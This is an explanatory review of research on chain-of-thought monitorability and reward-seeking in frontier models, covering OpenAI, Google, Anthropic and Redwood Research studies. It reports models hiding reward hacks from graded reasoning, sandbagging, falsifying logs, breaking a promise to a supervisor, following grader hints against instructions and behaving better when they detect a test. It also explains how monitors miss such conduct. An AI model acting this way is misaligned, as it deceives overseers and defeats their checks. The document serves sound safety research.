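A chain of thought can leave out some steps and still be monitorable. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought isn't completely faithful, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow it.

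### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** The researchers change something about a task, such as adding a hint. The monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning of why the model's behaviour changed.
- **Process:** The task has few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve. The monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
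- **Outcome-property:** The researchers can reliably measure some property of the output, such as whether code contains a reward hack. The monitor has to predict it from the reasoning.

The score is called g-mean². In its basic form, it is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of hacks and clears 90% of honest solutions scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. The intervention tests use an adapted version meant to count only the behaviour the intervention caused.

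OpenAI tracked the monitorability score through two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. The score rose over the first steps and then changed little. There were good reasons to expect a fall, since length limits encourage a model to write less, a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in a low reward, and its wording may drift. OpenAI concludes that reinforcement learning at current scales doesn't materially reduce monitorability, but acknowledges that it has only two data points and that much larger runs could be different.

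The early increase may be due to longer reasoning. In the same study, models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning often makes reasoning longer. If that explains the increase, it should disappear when researchers compare checkpoints on reasoning of similar length.

OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. One medium-sized model was well off the trend, but OpenAI trained each model only once, so this may be due to chance. A difference between two frontier runs could be due to chance for the same reason.

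### A false drop in the sandbagging test

One of the evaluations tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a task. Its monitorability score seemed to drop late in a frontier training run. Guan and colleagues found that the drop came from the way they had selected cases, so it was not evidence that the model had started to hide its sandbagging.

For each problem, the researchers sampled 30 answers with the intervention and 30 without it. The estimated effect was the difference in how often the model showed the behaviour. They originally kept every problem with an estimated effect above zero, but if the intervention does nothing, chance alone puts nearly half of the estimates above zero. As the real effect faded during training, ordinary mistakes made up a growing share of the remaining "sandbagging". The monitor found no evidence of sandbagging in the reasoning behind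 these mistakes because the reasoning contained none. When the researchers read samples from late in training, they found that many of the wrong answers were not the one the test had hinted at.

They now use 60% of each problem's samples to decide whether to keep the problem, which requires an effect of more than 1.96 standard errors, and calculate the score from the other 40%. A lucky result in the samples used for selection therefore can't inflate the score. With 18 samples in each condition, a rise from 2 wrong answers to 4 is only about 0.9 standard errors, so they drop the problem. A rise from 2 to 10 is about 3.2 standard errors, so they keep it.

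Under this rule, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, which is too few for OpenAI to report a score. The test could no longer measure monitorability after that point, so the corrected record doesn't show whether it held up. The same could happen with any test that needs a model to misbehave, because a well-trained model may stop misbehaving and leave the monitor with nothing to detect.

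### Control over written reasoning

A model that could control its chain of thought at will might keep concerning reasoning out of it, however good the monitor was. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested models for this ability, called controllability. Its more than 13,000 tasks combine questions from existing benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

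Controllability scores for the frontier models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often noticed that they were failing to comply but still didn't correct themselves. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. Among open models, larger ones had somewhat more control, and all of them had less control when they reasoned for longer. During Olmo 3's RL-Zero training on maths, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten.

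Following an arbitrary style rule is only a proxy for evading a monitor, and OpenAI acknowledges that this proxy could overestimate or underestimate the real ability. Scores also differ between developers. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Cheng (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. If Google kept the checkpoints, it could still find out when that control developed during training.

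### The lifecycle study

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., November 2026) examines how each part of a model's development affects monitorability. It uses two proxies, controllability and how much a model can do without any written reasoning. The second matters because a model that can solve a hard problem entirely in its activations doesn't need to write out how it did so.

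Pachocki and colleagues found that some architecture changes and lower perplexity in the base model improve unwritten reasoning. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues call unwritten reasoning and controllability imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

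This conclusion is much more pessimistic than the one OpenAI reached in December 2025, but the two are compatible. The earlier study measured monitorability during reinforcement learning and found little change. In the later one, pretraining and architecture improve models' unwritten reasoning. Each new model could therefore start reinforcement learning less monitorable than the last, even if no reinforcement learning run reduces monitorability.

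Outside evidence supports the link with pretraining. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) finds a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the models fine-tuned from them can do without a chain of thought. Base models with lower perplexity tend to be better in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't show that perplexity itself is responsible. The post also mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times. This would allow more steps of reasoning before the model has to write anything down. In its system card for the model, OpenAI acknowledges a decrease in monitorability.

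The ability to reason without writing may therefore be older than the first reinforcement learning checkpoint. To find when opaque reasoning began, researchers would have to test for this ability at pretraining checkpoints as well. These tests would show when the model became able to reason without writing, which could be long before it did so on tasks where it normally writes out its working.

### Does reinforcement learning increase control or reduce it?

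In March OpenAI found that controllability fell during reinforcement learning, but in November it found that reinforcement learning can raise controllability. These findings don't contradict each other, since the March finding covers a single training run and the November finding shows only that an increase is possible. But they would lead a developer to expect opposite results from the next run, so the reason for the difference matters.

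The training data could explain it. The Olmo run started from a base model and rewarded only correct answers to maths problems. Because it didn't reward following instructions, the model's score could fall simply because it became worse at following any instruction. A frontier model's training probably also includes tasks that reward following instructions in the answer, and this behaviour could spread to the reasoning. Model size may also matter, since Olmo has 7 billion parameters and the March study found more control in larger models.

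The measure may matter just as much. A chain of thought presumably has to follow an instruction from beginning to end to count, which makes long reasoning more likely to fail. The arithmetic is the same as for answers that count only when every token is right, with sentences in place of tokens:

| | Compliance per sentence | Sentences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 99.0% | 100 | 37% |
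| Late, with longer reasoning | 99.0% | 330 | 3.6% |
| Late, with longer reasoning and more control | 99.2% | 400 | 4.0% |

In the second row, the score falls tenfold although the model's control over each sentence hasn't changed. In the third, the score falls ninefold even though control has improved. These numbers are invented, but the March study found that control declines as models reason for longer. If the Olmo model's responses grew during training, as R1-Zero's did, that could account for some or all of the fall.

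None of these explanations has decisive evidence. Training data seems the most promising, because it could produce a real increase in one run and a real decrease in another. Olmo 3 would be a good model for testing this, since its RL-Zero variants were trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning on different tasks. Researchers could measure controllability throughout the maths and instruction-following runs, scoring each sentence separately. If control per sentence rose in the instruction-following run and fell in the maths run, the data would be the main cause.

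### Reward hacks that a Google model stopped mentioning

So far, the rewards have depended on what the model did, not on its written reasoning. If the grader can also see the chain of thought, a model that writes "let's cheat" may get a lower reward than one that cheats without comment. Training then teaches the model not to mention cheating, whether or not it also discourages the cheating.

In a passage quoted by Cheng, Google's model safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run in which the reward process had access to the model's thoughts. The run wasn't part of any production model. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common.

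If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start the figures would be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

Silent hacks would have quadrupled, but hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%, far less than the 61% fall in the use of hacking terms. The model may have begun to describe its hacks in fewer or milder words before it stopped mentioning them. A developer who counted suspicious words would then have seen hacking appear to decline while it was becoming more common.

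Google compared this run with a similar later one, in which the reward process no longer had access to the model's thoughts. In the later run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the access caused the change in the earlier run, and few studies of frontier developers' own training have any control. But there was only one run of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance or to other changes between the runs.

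The published figures are for the beginning and end of training, so an onset defined as the point where 20% of hacks are silent could lie almost anywhere in the run. Google could narrow it down by publishing the share of silent hacks for the rollouts in between.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning, which is against its policy. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. A new automated system found the problem in training runs for models that OpenAI had already released. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

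OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, whose *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes two main lines of evidence. First, giving the graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave. Second, the monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.

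A before-and-after comparison like the second can't separate the effect of the grading from the effects of everything else in the same stage. If ordinary training raised monitorability while the grading lowered it, the score could stay flat. OpenAI addressed this for GPT-5.4 Instant by rerunning the training and found the score unaffected. It didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the evidence for that model is weaker.

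Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI. It estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. The evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but both tests could have missed a small one.

OpenAI's test of the graders could miss small effects. It found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access that had slightly different prompts. Redwood points out that if the two graders without access disagree 3% of the time, the comparison couldn't detect whether seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores.

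Redwood also describes how the monitorability score could miss real damage. Suppose a model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader marks down only those. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts, so the penalty would apply to about 15 rollouts in a million. (The review's figure, 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, is ten times too high.) If the run used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, those rollouts would still contain about 150 million tokens. The model might learn to leave out the goal while reasoning as before on all other subjects, and the score wouldn't change.

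Redwood tentatively estimates a 3% chance that grading suppressed mentions of such goals or other concerning thoughts. Even if it did, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was planning it. The main loss would be evidence that the model had misaligned goals.

Averaging makes even larger changes hard to see. In Google's run, the share of hacks that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the share that a monitor catches fell by the same amount in only one of 24 equally weighted environments, and the monitor never raised a false alarm, the average score would drop by about 0.01. Researchers looking for the effect of a particular pressure should therefore examine the environment where they expect it, as Google did with reward hacks.

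OpenAI also ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. All but one applied grading pressure to more samples than any released model had received, and the properties they examined, including how confident the reasoning sounded, didn't change. Redwood finds this compelling for those properties but suspects that others might change much faster. It would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with rare admissions of misaligned goals.

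Anthropic made a similar mistake in a larger share of its training. According to Redwood, reward processes had access to the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Avoiding such accidents may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Redwood notes that rewards for a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones. If an earlier model learned to leave things out of its reasoning, a new model could inherit the habit, and none of the new model's checkpoints would show where it came from.

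### What outsiders can check

These records cover the models people most want to know about, trained with reinforcement learning on a scale that outside researchers can't reproduce. But the developer decides which runs to report and how often to test them. Two runs with flat monitorability are much less reassuring if OpenAI chose them from ten than if it tested only two. Widely spaced tests could also miss a temporary fall.

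Some of the missing information is commercially sensitive. Redwood could not judge how much pressure the accidental grading had applied without knowing the scale of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, information that companies keep secret. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, and Redwood found the resulting post reasonable if it gave the company the benefit of the doubt. Redwood says the post is "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes that OpenAI would report selectively.

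Outsiders can at least apply the same tests to finished models. Guan and colleagues released most of OpenAI's monitorability datasets and the code for the score, and OpenAI has added results to its system cards for models as far back as o3. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Such tests can reveal a decline from one model to the next without depending on the developer's choice of runs, but tracing the decline to a stage of training requires access to the intermediate checkpoints.

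## Developers' records of reasoning about graders and tests

Monitorability scores don't show what a model is reasoning about. OpenAI and Apollo Research have also published how often the model reasoned about graders and tests in the o3 run that produced the line "(makes illusions)". They later tested whether the model's behaviour depended on what it believed a grader would reward. Anthropic has looked for similar changes in the activations of its Claude models.

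### Metagaming in o3

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya borrow a term from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about grading or oversight outside the scenario the task describes. This counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the oversight or hasn't decided whether it is in training, in a test or talking to a real user. Late in the training run, o3 sometimes speculated about "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in the same chain of thought, as if they were the same thing.

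The researchers compared checkpoints from early and late in a part of o3's reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities, before any safety training. Another language model read each chain of thought and labelled whether it contained metagaming. The researchers also used labels for particular test environments, such as whether the model had discussed what the environment rewarded. A narrower label covered statements that a task was a test of alignment. The share of samples with such a statement rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although this part of training included no alignment tasks, and stayed at zero on hard engineering tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of task.

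In a test where the model can falsify a log to avoid a penalty, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Incentives mattered more. In another test, the model was told that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training in this version, but not in a version where a score below the threshold would block deployment. A developer who had used only the second version would not have found an onset.

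In some tests, counting misaligned actions would also have missed the change. In the survey test that produced the "makes illusions" line, the share of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it started. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments, and the researchers found no misaligned persona like those that appear in emergent misalignment. But the model increasingly searched its environment for a grader.

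The effects of the later safety training varied widely between tests. On an impossible coding task, the rate of metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% at the late checkpoint to 58.3% in the released o3. On the log test, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On the test with the deployment threshold, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

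The large fall on the log test is hard to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether safety training had taught the model to report honestly for good reasons or to stop writing about graders.

Written metagaming also increased in more recent training runs at OpenAI. It is rare in real use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample. Those figures include only cases that an automatic filter had flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

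### A choice between an instruction and a reward hint

The alignment tests are long and complicated, so it is hard to tell what the model is responding to. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a companion post, describes a much simpler test. The prompt asks for an even number, but stray metadata indicates that an odd number will earn the reward. The gaming rate is how often the model gives an odd number.

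The late checkpoint gamed the test more often than the early one under every wording the researchers tried, and more often than the released o3. The model ignored the hint when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss", and it became more likely over training to follow hints labelled "score" or "grade". This suggests that it did not act on the hint merely because the hint stood out in a short prompt. The late checkpoint even followed a hint that it had to decode in its chain of thought because it was written in Brainfuck, a notoriously unreadable programming language.

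Confusion about the instructions doesn't seem to be the cause either. The researchers told the model, in increasingly emphatic terms, that following the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want it to. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint. It also gamed the test when the prompt stated that a human would read its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the threat was a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

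In the comments, one reader argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would be unlikely to fall for such a simple trap, so the late checkpoint was probably just seeking the immediate reward. One of the researchers replied that nothing in training had yet given the model a reason to hide misbehaviour, so a model with either motive might fall for it. The test can therefore show that reward hints gained influence during training, but it is poor evidence of why the model follows them.

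### Changing what a checkpoint believes about its grader

A model aimed at doing what its developer intended and one aimed at a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what checkpoints believed the grader rewarded and measured how much the checkpoints' behaviour changed, to tell the two apart. They define reward-seeking as this sensitivity to beliefs about the grader.

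They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as whether a Python program builds a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. For each checkpoint, they:

1. Wrote a description of a fictional world in which OpenAI's automated grader prefers comprehensions, and another in which OpenAI's leadership prefers loops.
2. Had a language model turn each description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
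3. Fine-tuned a copy of the checkpoint on both sets of documents, about 20 million tokens in total.
4. Fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, so that the grader prefers loops and the leadership prefers comprehensions.
5. Gave both copies ordinary coding tasks that mention neither preference, and compared how often they used comprehensions.

The difference between the two copies is the grader gap:

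gap = (rate when the grader prefers comprehensions) − (rate when the grader prefers loops)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the checkpoint followed the leadership's preference instead. The documents describe each party's preference but never show an AI model acting on it, because the checkpoint might imitate such an example.

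The documents need to include opposing preferences. Højmark and colleagues first tried documents about one party at a time, on models they had trained to please a known party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, if the documents gave only the grader's preference, a model that follows the grader might be assuming that users want the same thing.

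They measured two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The parties were the grader, the leadership, people who use AI coding assistants, and a fictional European law that served as a control. With six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions, they fine-tuned 36 models for each checkpoint, or 144 for the four evenly spaced checkpoints they tested.

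### Results at the early and late checkpoints

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over each of its three opponents grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between the other parties, which served as the control, changed much less, though the gap between users and European law probably grew too (estimated probability 98%). The grader's advantage clearly rose on short Python tasks, but the evidence for an increase on a set of longer programming exercises was weak.

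The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and the leadership demands honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. The researchers tested the model on a coding task that requires a restricted editing tool. To get access, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool.

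| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The paper mostly reports gaps in log-odds, because rates near 0% or 100% have little room to change. On that scale, the honesty gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. This means the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one.

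Before any fine-tuning on documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so most of the gap between its two fine-tuned copies comes from the one that learned the grader rewards honesty. The late checkpoint may have been acting all along as if the grader rewarded finishing. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below the usual rate, probably because they all discuss honesty at length.

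A log-falsification test showed a similar difference between the checkpoints. The method also passed a check on two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. For comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS 120B and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that GPT-OSS 120B learned to seek reward more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

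These results don't show exactly when reward-seeking began. The early checkpoint already had a 16-point honesty gap, so with a low threshold the onset may come before the first checkpoint tested. With a threshold of 50 points, the onset lies somewhere between the early and late checkpoints, the only two on which the researchers ran the honesty experiment. They could narrow the interval with fairly little extra work, since testing one behaviour with one pair of parties takes just two fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

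Random variation would eventually limit the precision, because each rate comes from a single fine-tuning run. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. The true variation is probably larger, since the five sets of documents shared more than 80% of their contents. A four-point spread is trivial beside a rise from 16 to 78 points, but it could matter when comparing neighbouring checkpoints.

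### Why the readable evidence disagrees

Højmark and colleagues also tried simpler measures on the same o3 run. In one, they stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, with no fine-tuning. In another, a language model read the transcripts and labelled whether o3 said it was trying to satisfy a grader and whether its final action was aimed at one.

| Measure | Change from early to late checkpoint |
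|---|---|
| Metagaming in the chain of thought | Rose |
| Searching files for a grader, on tests of reward-seeking | Rose |
| Saying that it is trying to satisfy a grader | Roughly flat, or fell |
| Acting to satisfy a grader | Roughly flat, or fell |
| Gap when the prompt states the preferences | Mixed |
| Gap when documents instil the preferences | Rose |

The disagreement is therefore partly within what the model wrote, not only between what it wrote and what it did. It wrote about grading more often, but on tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, it wrote that it was trying to please the grader in about 30% of transcripts at both checkpoints.

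The researchers say metagaming spoiled the readable measures. A prompt in which a grader and OpenAI's leadership want different things looks like a test, and a model that recognises the test may respond to what the tester seems to want. In one example, the late checkpoint wrote that the grader preferred double quotation marks, raised the possibility that the dataset was testing loyalty to OpenAI, and used single quotation marks.

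Such clear cases were very rare in o3, so they can't account for much of the disagreement. The explanation must depend mainly on a vaguer effect, in which the late checkpoint's reasoning covers so many theories about the test that nobody can tell which one determined its answer. That may well happen, but it is hard to check. Højmark and colleagues concede that the readable measures would be expected to stay flat whether reward-seeking had grown but was hidden by the metagaming, or had not grown at all. They also judge the prompt-based test a failure partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase, which makes that part of the argument somewhat circular.

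Some of the disagreement arises because the late checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, as a standard benchmark showed. It also responded less when the prompt explicitly told it which party to please. Any test that relies on the model acting on information in its prompt would therefore show a smaller gap at the late checkpoint, even if its disposition towards graders hadn't changed.

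The opposite bias could affect the belief-based test, because the late checkpoint recalled the documents more often. In the longest fifth of its chains of thought on ten of the tests, it mentioned the documents' claims about 11% of the time, versus about 1% for the early checkpoint. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers kept only samples in which the model had correctly recalled a preference. The grader gap still grew on average, with a probability of at least 99.7%. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on each of those ten tests, and none on several tests.

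Better recall may itself be part of reward-seeking. When either checkpoint mentioned the documents, it almost always mentioned the grader's preference and hardly ever anyone else's. Perhaps reinforcement learning mainly made o3 reason about graders without being prompted. Tests that state the grader's preference in the prompt would then find similar reward-seeking at both checkpoints, because neither would have to recall it. This explanation fits most of the evidence without assuming that the late checkpoint gamed the test. But if the filtered result is right, better recall can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also grew among samples that had recalled the preference.

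The belief-based result is the stronger evidence that something about o3's response to graders changed, because it compares behaviour under opposite beliefs and includes controls that don't involve the grader. However, it covers only one run of one model. The researchers didn't test the released o3, where the method would be especially useful. If the released model's honesty on the log test still depends on its beliefs about the grader, safety training probably hid the metagaming instead of removing the motive.

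### Features that grew during Claude's post-training

In its 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic looked for a related change inside the model by comparing a snapshot from early in post-training (the stages after pretraining) with the final model. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot, checked that it reconstructed other snapshots' activations about equally well, and ran the early and final models on the same eight sets of text. For each set, they ranked features by how much their average activation had increased.

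Several features related to fakery were among the ten that had grown most on tests that tempt the model to misbehave. One responds to false or suspicious content, another to fictional content, a third to machine-generated text, and a fourth to discussions of AI safety and the online communities that debate it. Hardly any features changed on ordinary pretraining documents.

As training went on, the model also wrote more often that it was being tested. The features could have grown simply because they respond to those remarks. To rule this out for one set of scenarios, the synthetic honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompt, before the model had written anything. The feature for false or suspicious content still grew more than any other.

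This may be partly because the honeypots closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so the model could have learned to recognise that style in particular. The lists also contained many features with no obvious connection to tests, such as one for colons in a data format, and people had to pick out the relevant ones.

The researchers then suppressed the four features, six related ones and four directions obtained from contrasting prompts, such as "fictional scenario" and "real scenario". They suppressed one at a time and counted misaligned actions:

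| Test | Said it was a test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Highest rate with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of these directions made the model less likely to say it was being tested, but many of these suppressions caused little or no misbehaviour. Suppressing ten random features caused none, so the misbehaviour isn't simply a result of disturbing the model. Even the highest misbehaviour rate was below that of the older Claude Sonnet 4, which was about 11% with nothing suppressed.

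Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested accounts for some, but not all, of the model's good behaviour. Results from the early snapshot support both parts of this conclusion. That snapshot misbehaved slightly even without its test awareness suppressed, and much more with it suppressed, sometimes more than Claude Sonnet 4. If post-training had improved only test awareness, suppressing it should have made the final model behave about as badly as the early one.

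Anthropic suspects that the model could already recognise tests near the start of post-training and came to give that ability more weight. OpenAI's evidence is consistent with this. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya asked o3 directly whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, its accuracy didn't improve significantly over the period in which its spontaneous remarks about tests became ten times as common. Searching for when a model could first recognise a test could therefore give a much earlier date than searching for when it began to do so unprompted.

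Comparing two snapshots shows only that these features grew at some point during post-training. But the autoencoder also worked on other snapshots, so Anthropic could use it to plot each feature throughout the process.

### System cards from 2026

Anthropic's later system cards extend this work from tests to training. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early snapshots that speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and tailored their output accordingly. A monitor that reads activations also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

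The card for Claude Fable 5 comes closer to a record over time. Anthropic trained simple classifiers on the model's activations and found that it represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit. That difference grew over training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation was contributing to that reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) caution that these findings show awareness of graders and do not directly measure reward-seeking.

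Sparse autoencoders remain in use alongside the newer monitors. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's methods, reports that the company trained one on a post-training snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview and found features for concepts such as "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

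These measurements could show a concern with graders earlier than the chain of thought does, because they don't depend on the model writing anything down. But if the monitor wrongly flags even a few per cent of ordinary episodes, most of the detections behind the 5% figure could be mistakes.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

Nobody has traced o3's metagaming to a particular reward, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless habit to one. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

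OpenAI first clearly saw ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for the word to be included in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming. The habit may have started earlier.

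A larger increase with GPT-5.4 prompted a second investigation. This time OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This comparison resembles estimating the selection term in the Price equation, with the reward as a proxy for the effect of the update.

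The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit also spread to responses without it. OpenAI plotted mentions of goblins over training with and without the prompt, and the two rates grew by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. Supervised fine-tuning may then have reinforced it, because OpenAI reused some of the models' outputs as training examples. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

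OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, about four months after it first clearly noticed the model's habit of mentioning goblins. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had a Nerdy setting. The habit began in an earlier model, so a search of only GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning run would not have found its origin.

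The word "goblin" is easy to count, because a program can search saved outputs from every training step and the word means much the same thing throughout. OpenAI had counted it by November 2025, but the habit looked harmless then, and the company found the cause only months later, when the habit had become much more common. Words such as "watchers" in o3's reasoning are harder to count, because their meaning changed during training and a simple count would mix the old use with the new.

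OpenAI could still try the same audit on o3's stranger vocabulary by comparing the rewards for saved rollouts on the same task with and without words such as "illusions". The result would need more careful interpretation than the goblin result did, because the Nerdy reward scored text that contained the creatures, whereas a reward based only on o3's answers would not have scored the odd words in its reasoning. If rollouts with those words earned higher rewards, the words might have helped o3 reach better answers, or they might only have tended to appear alongside something else that did.
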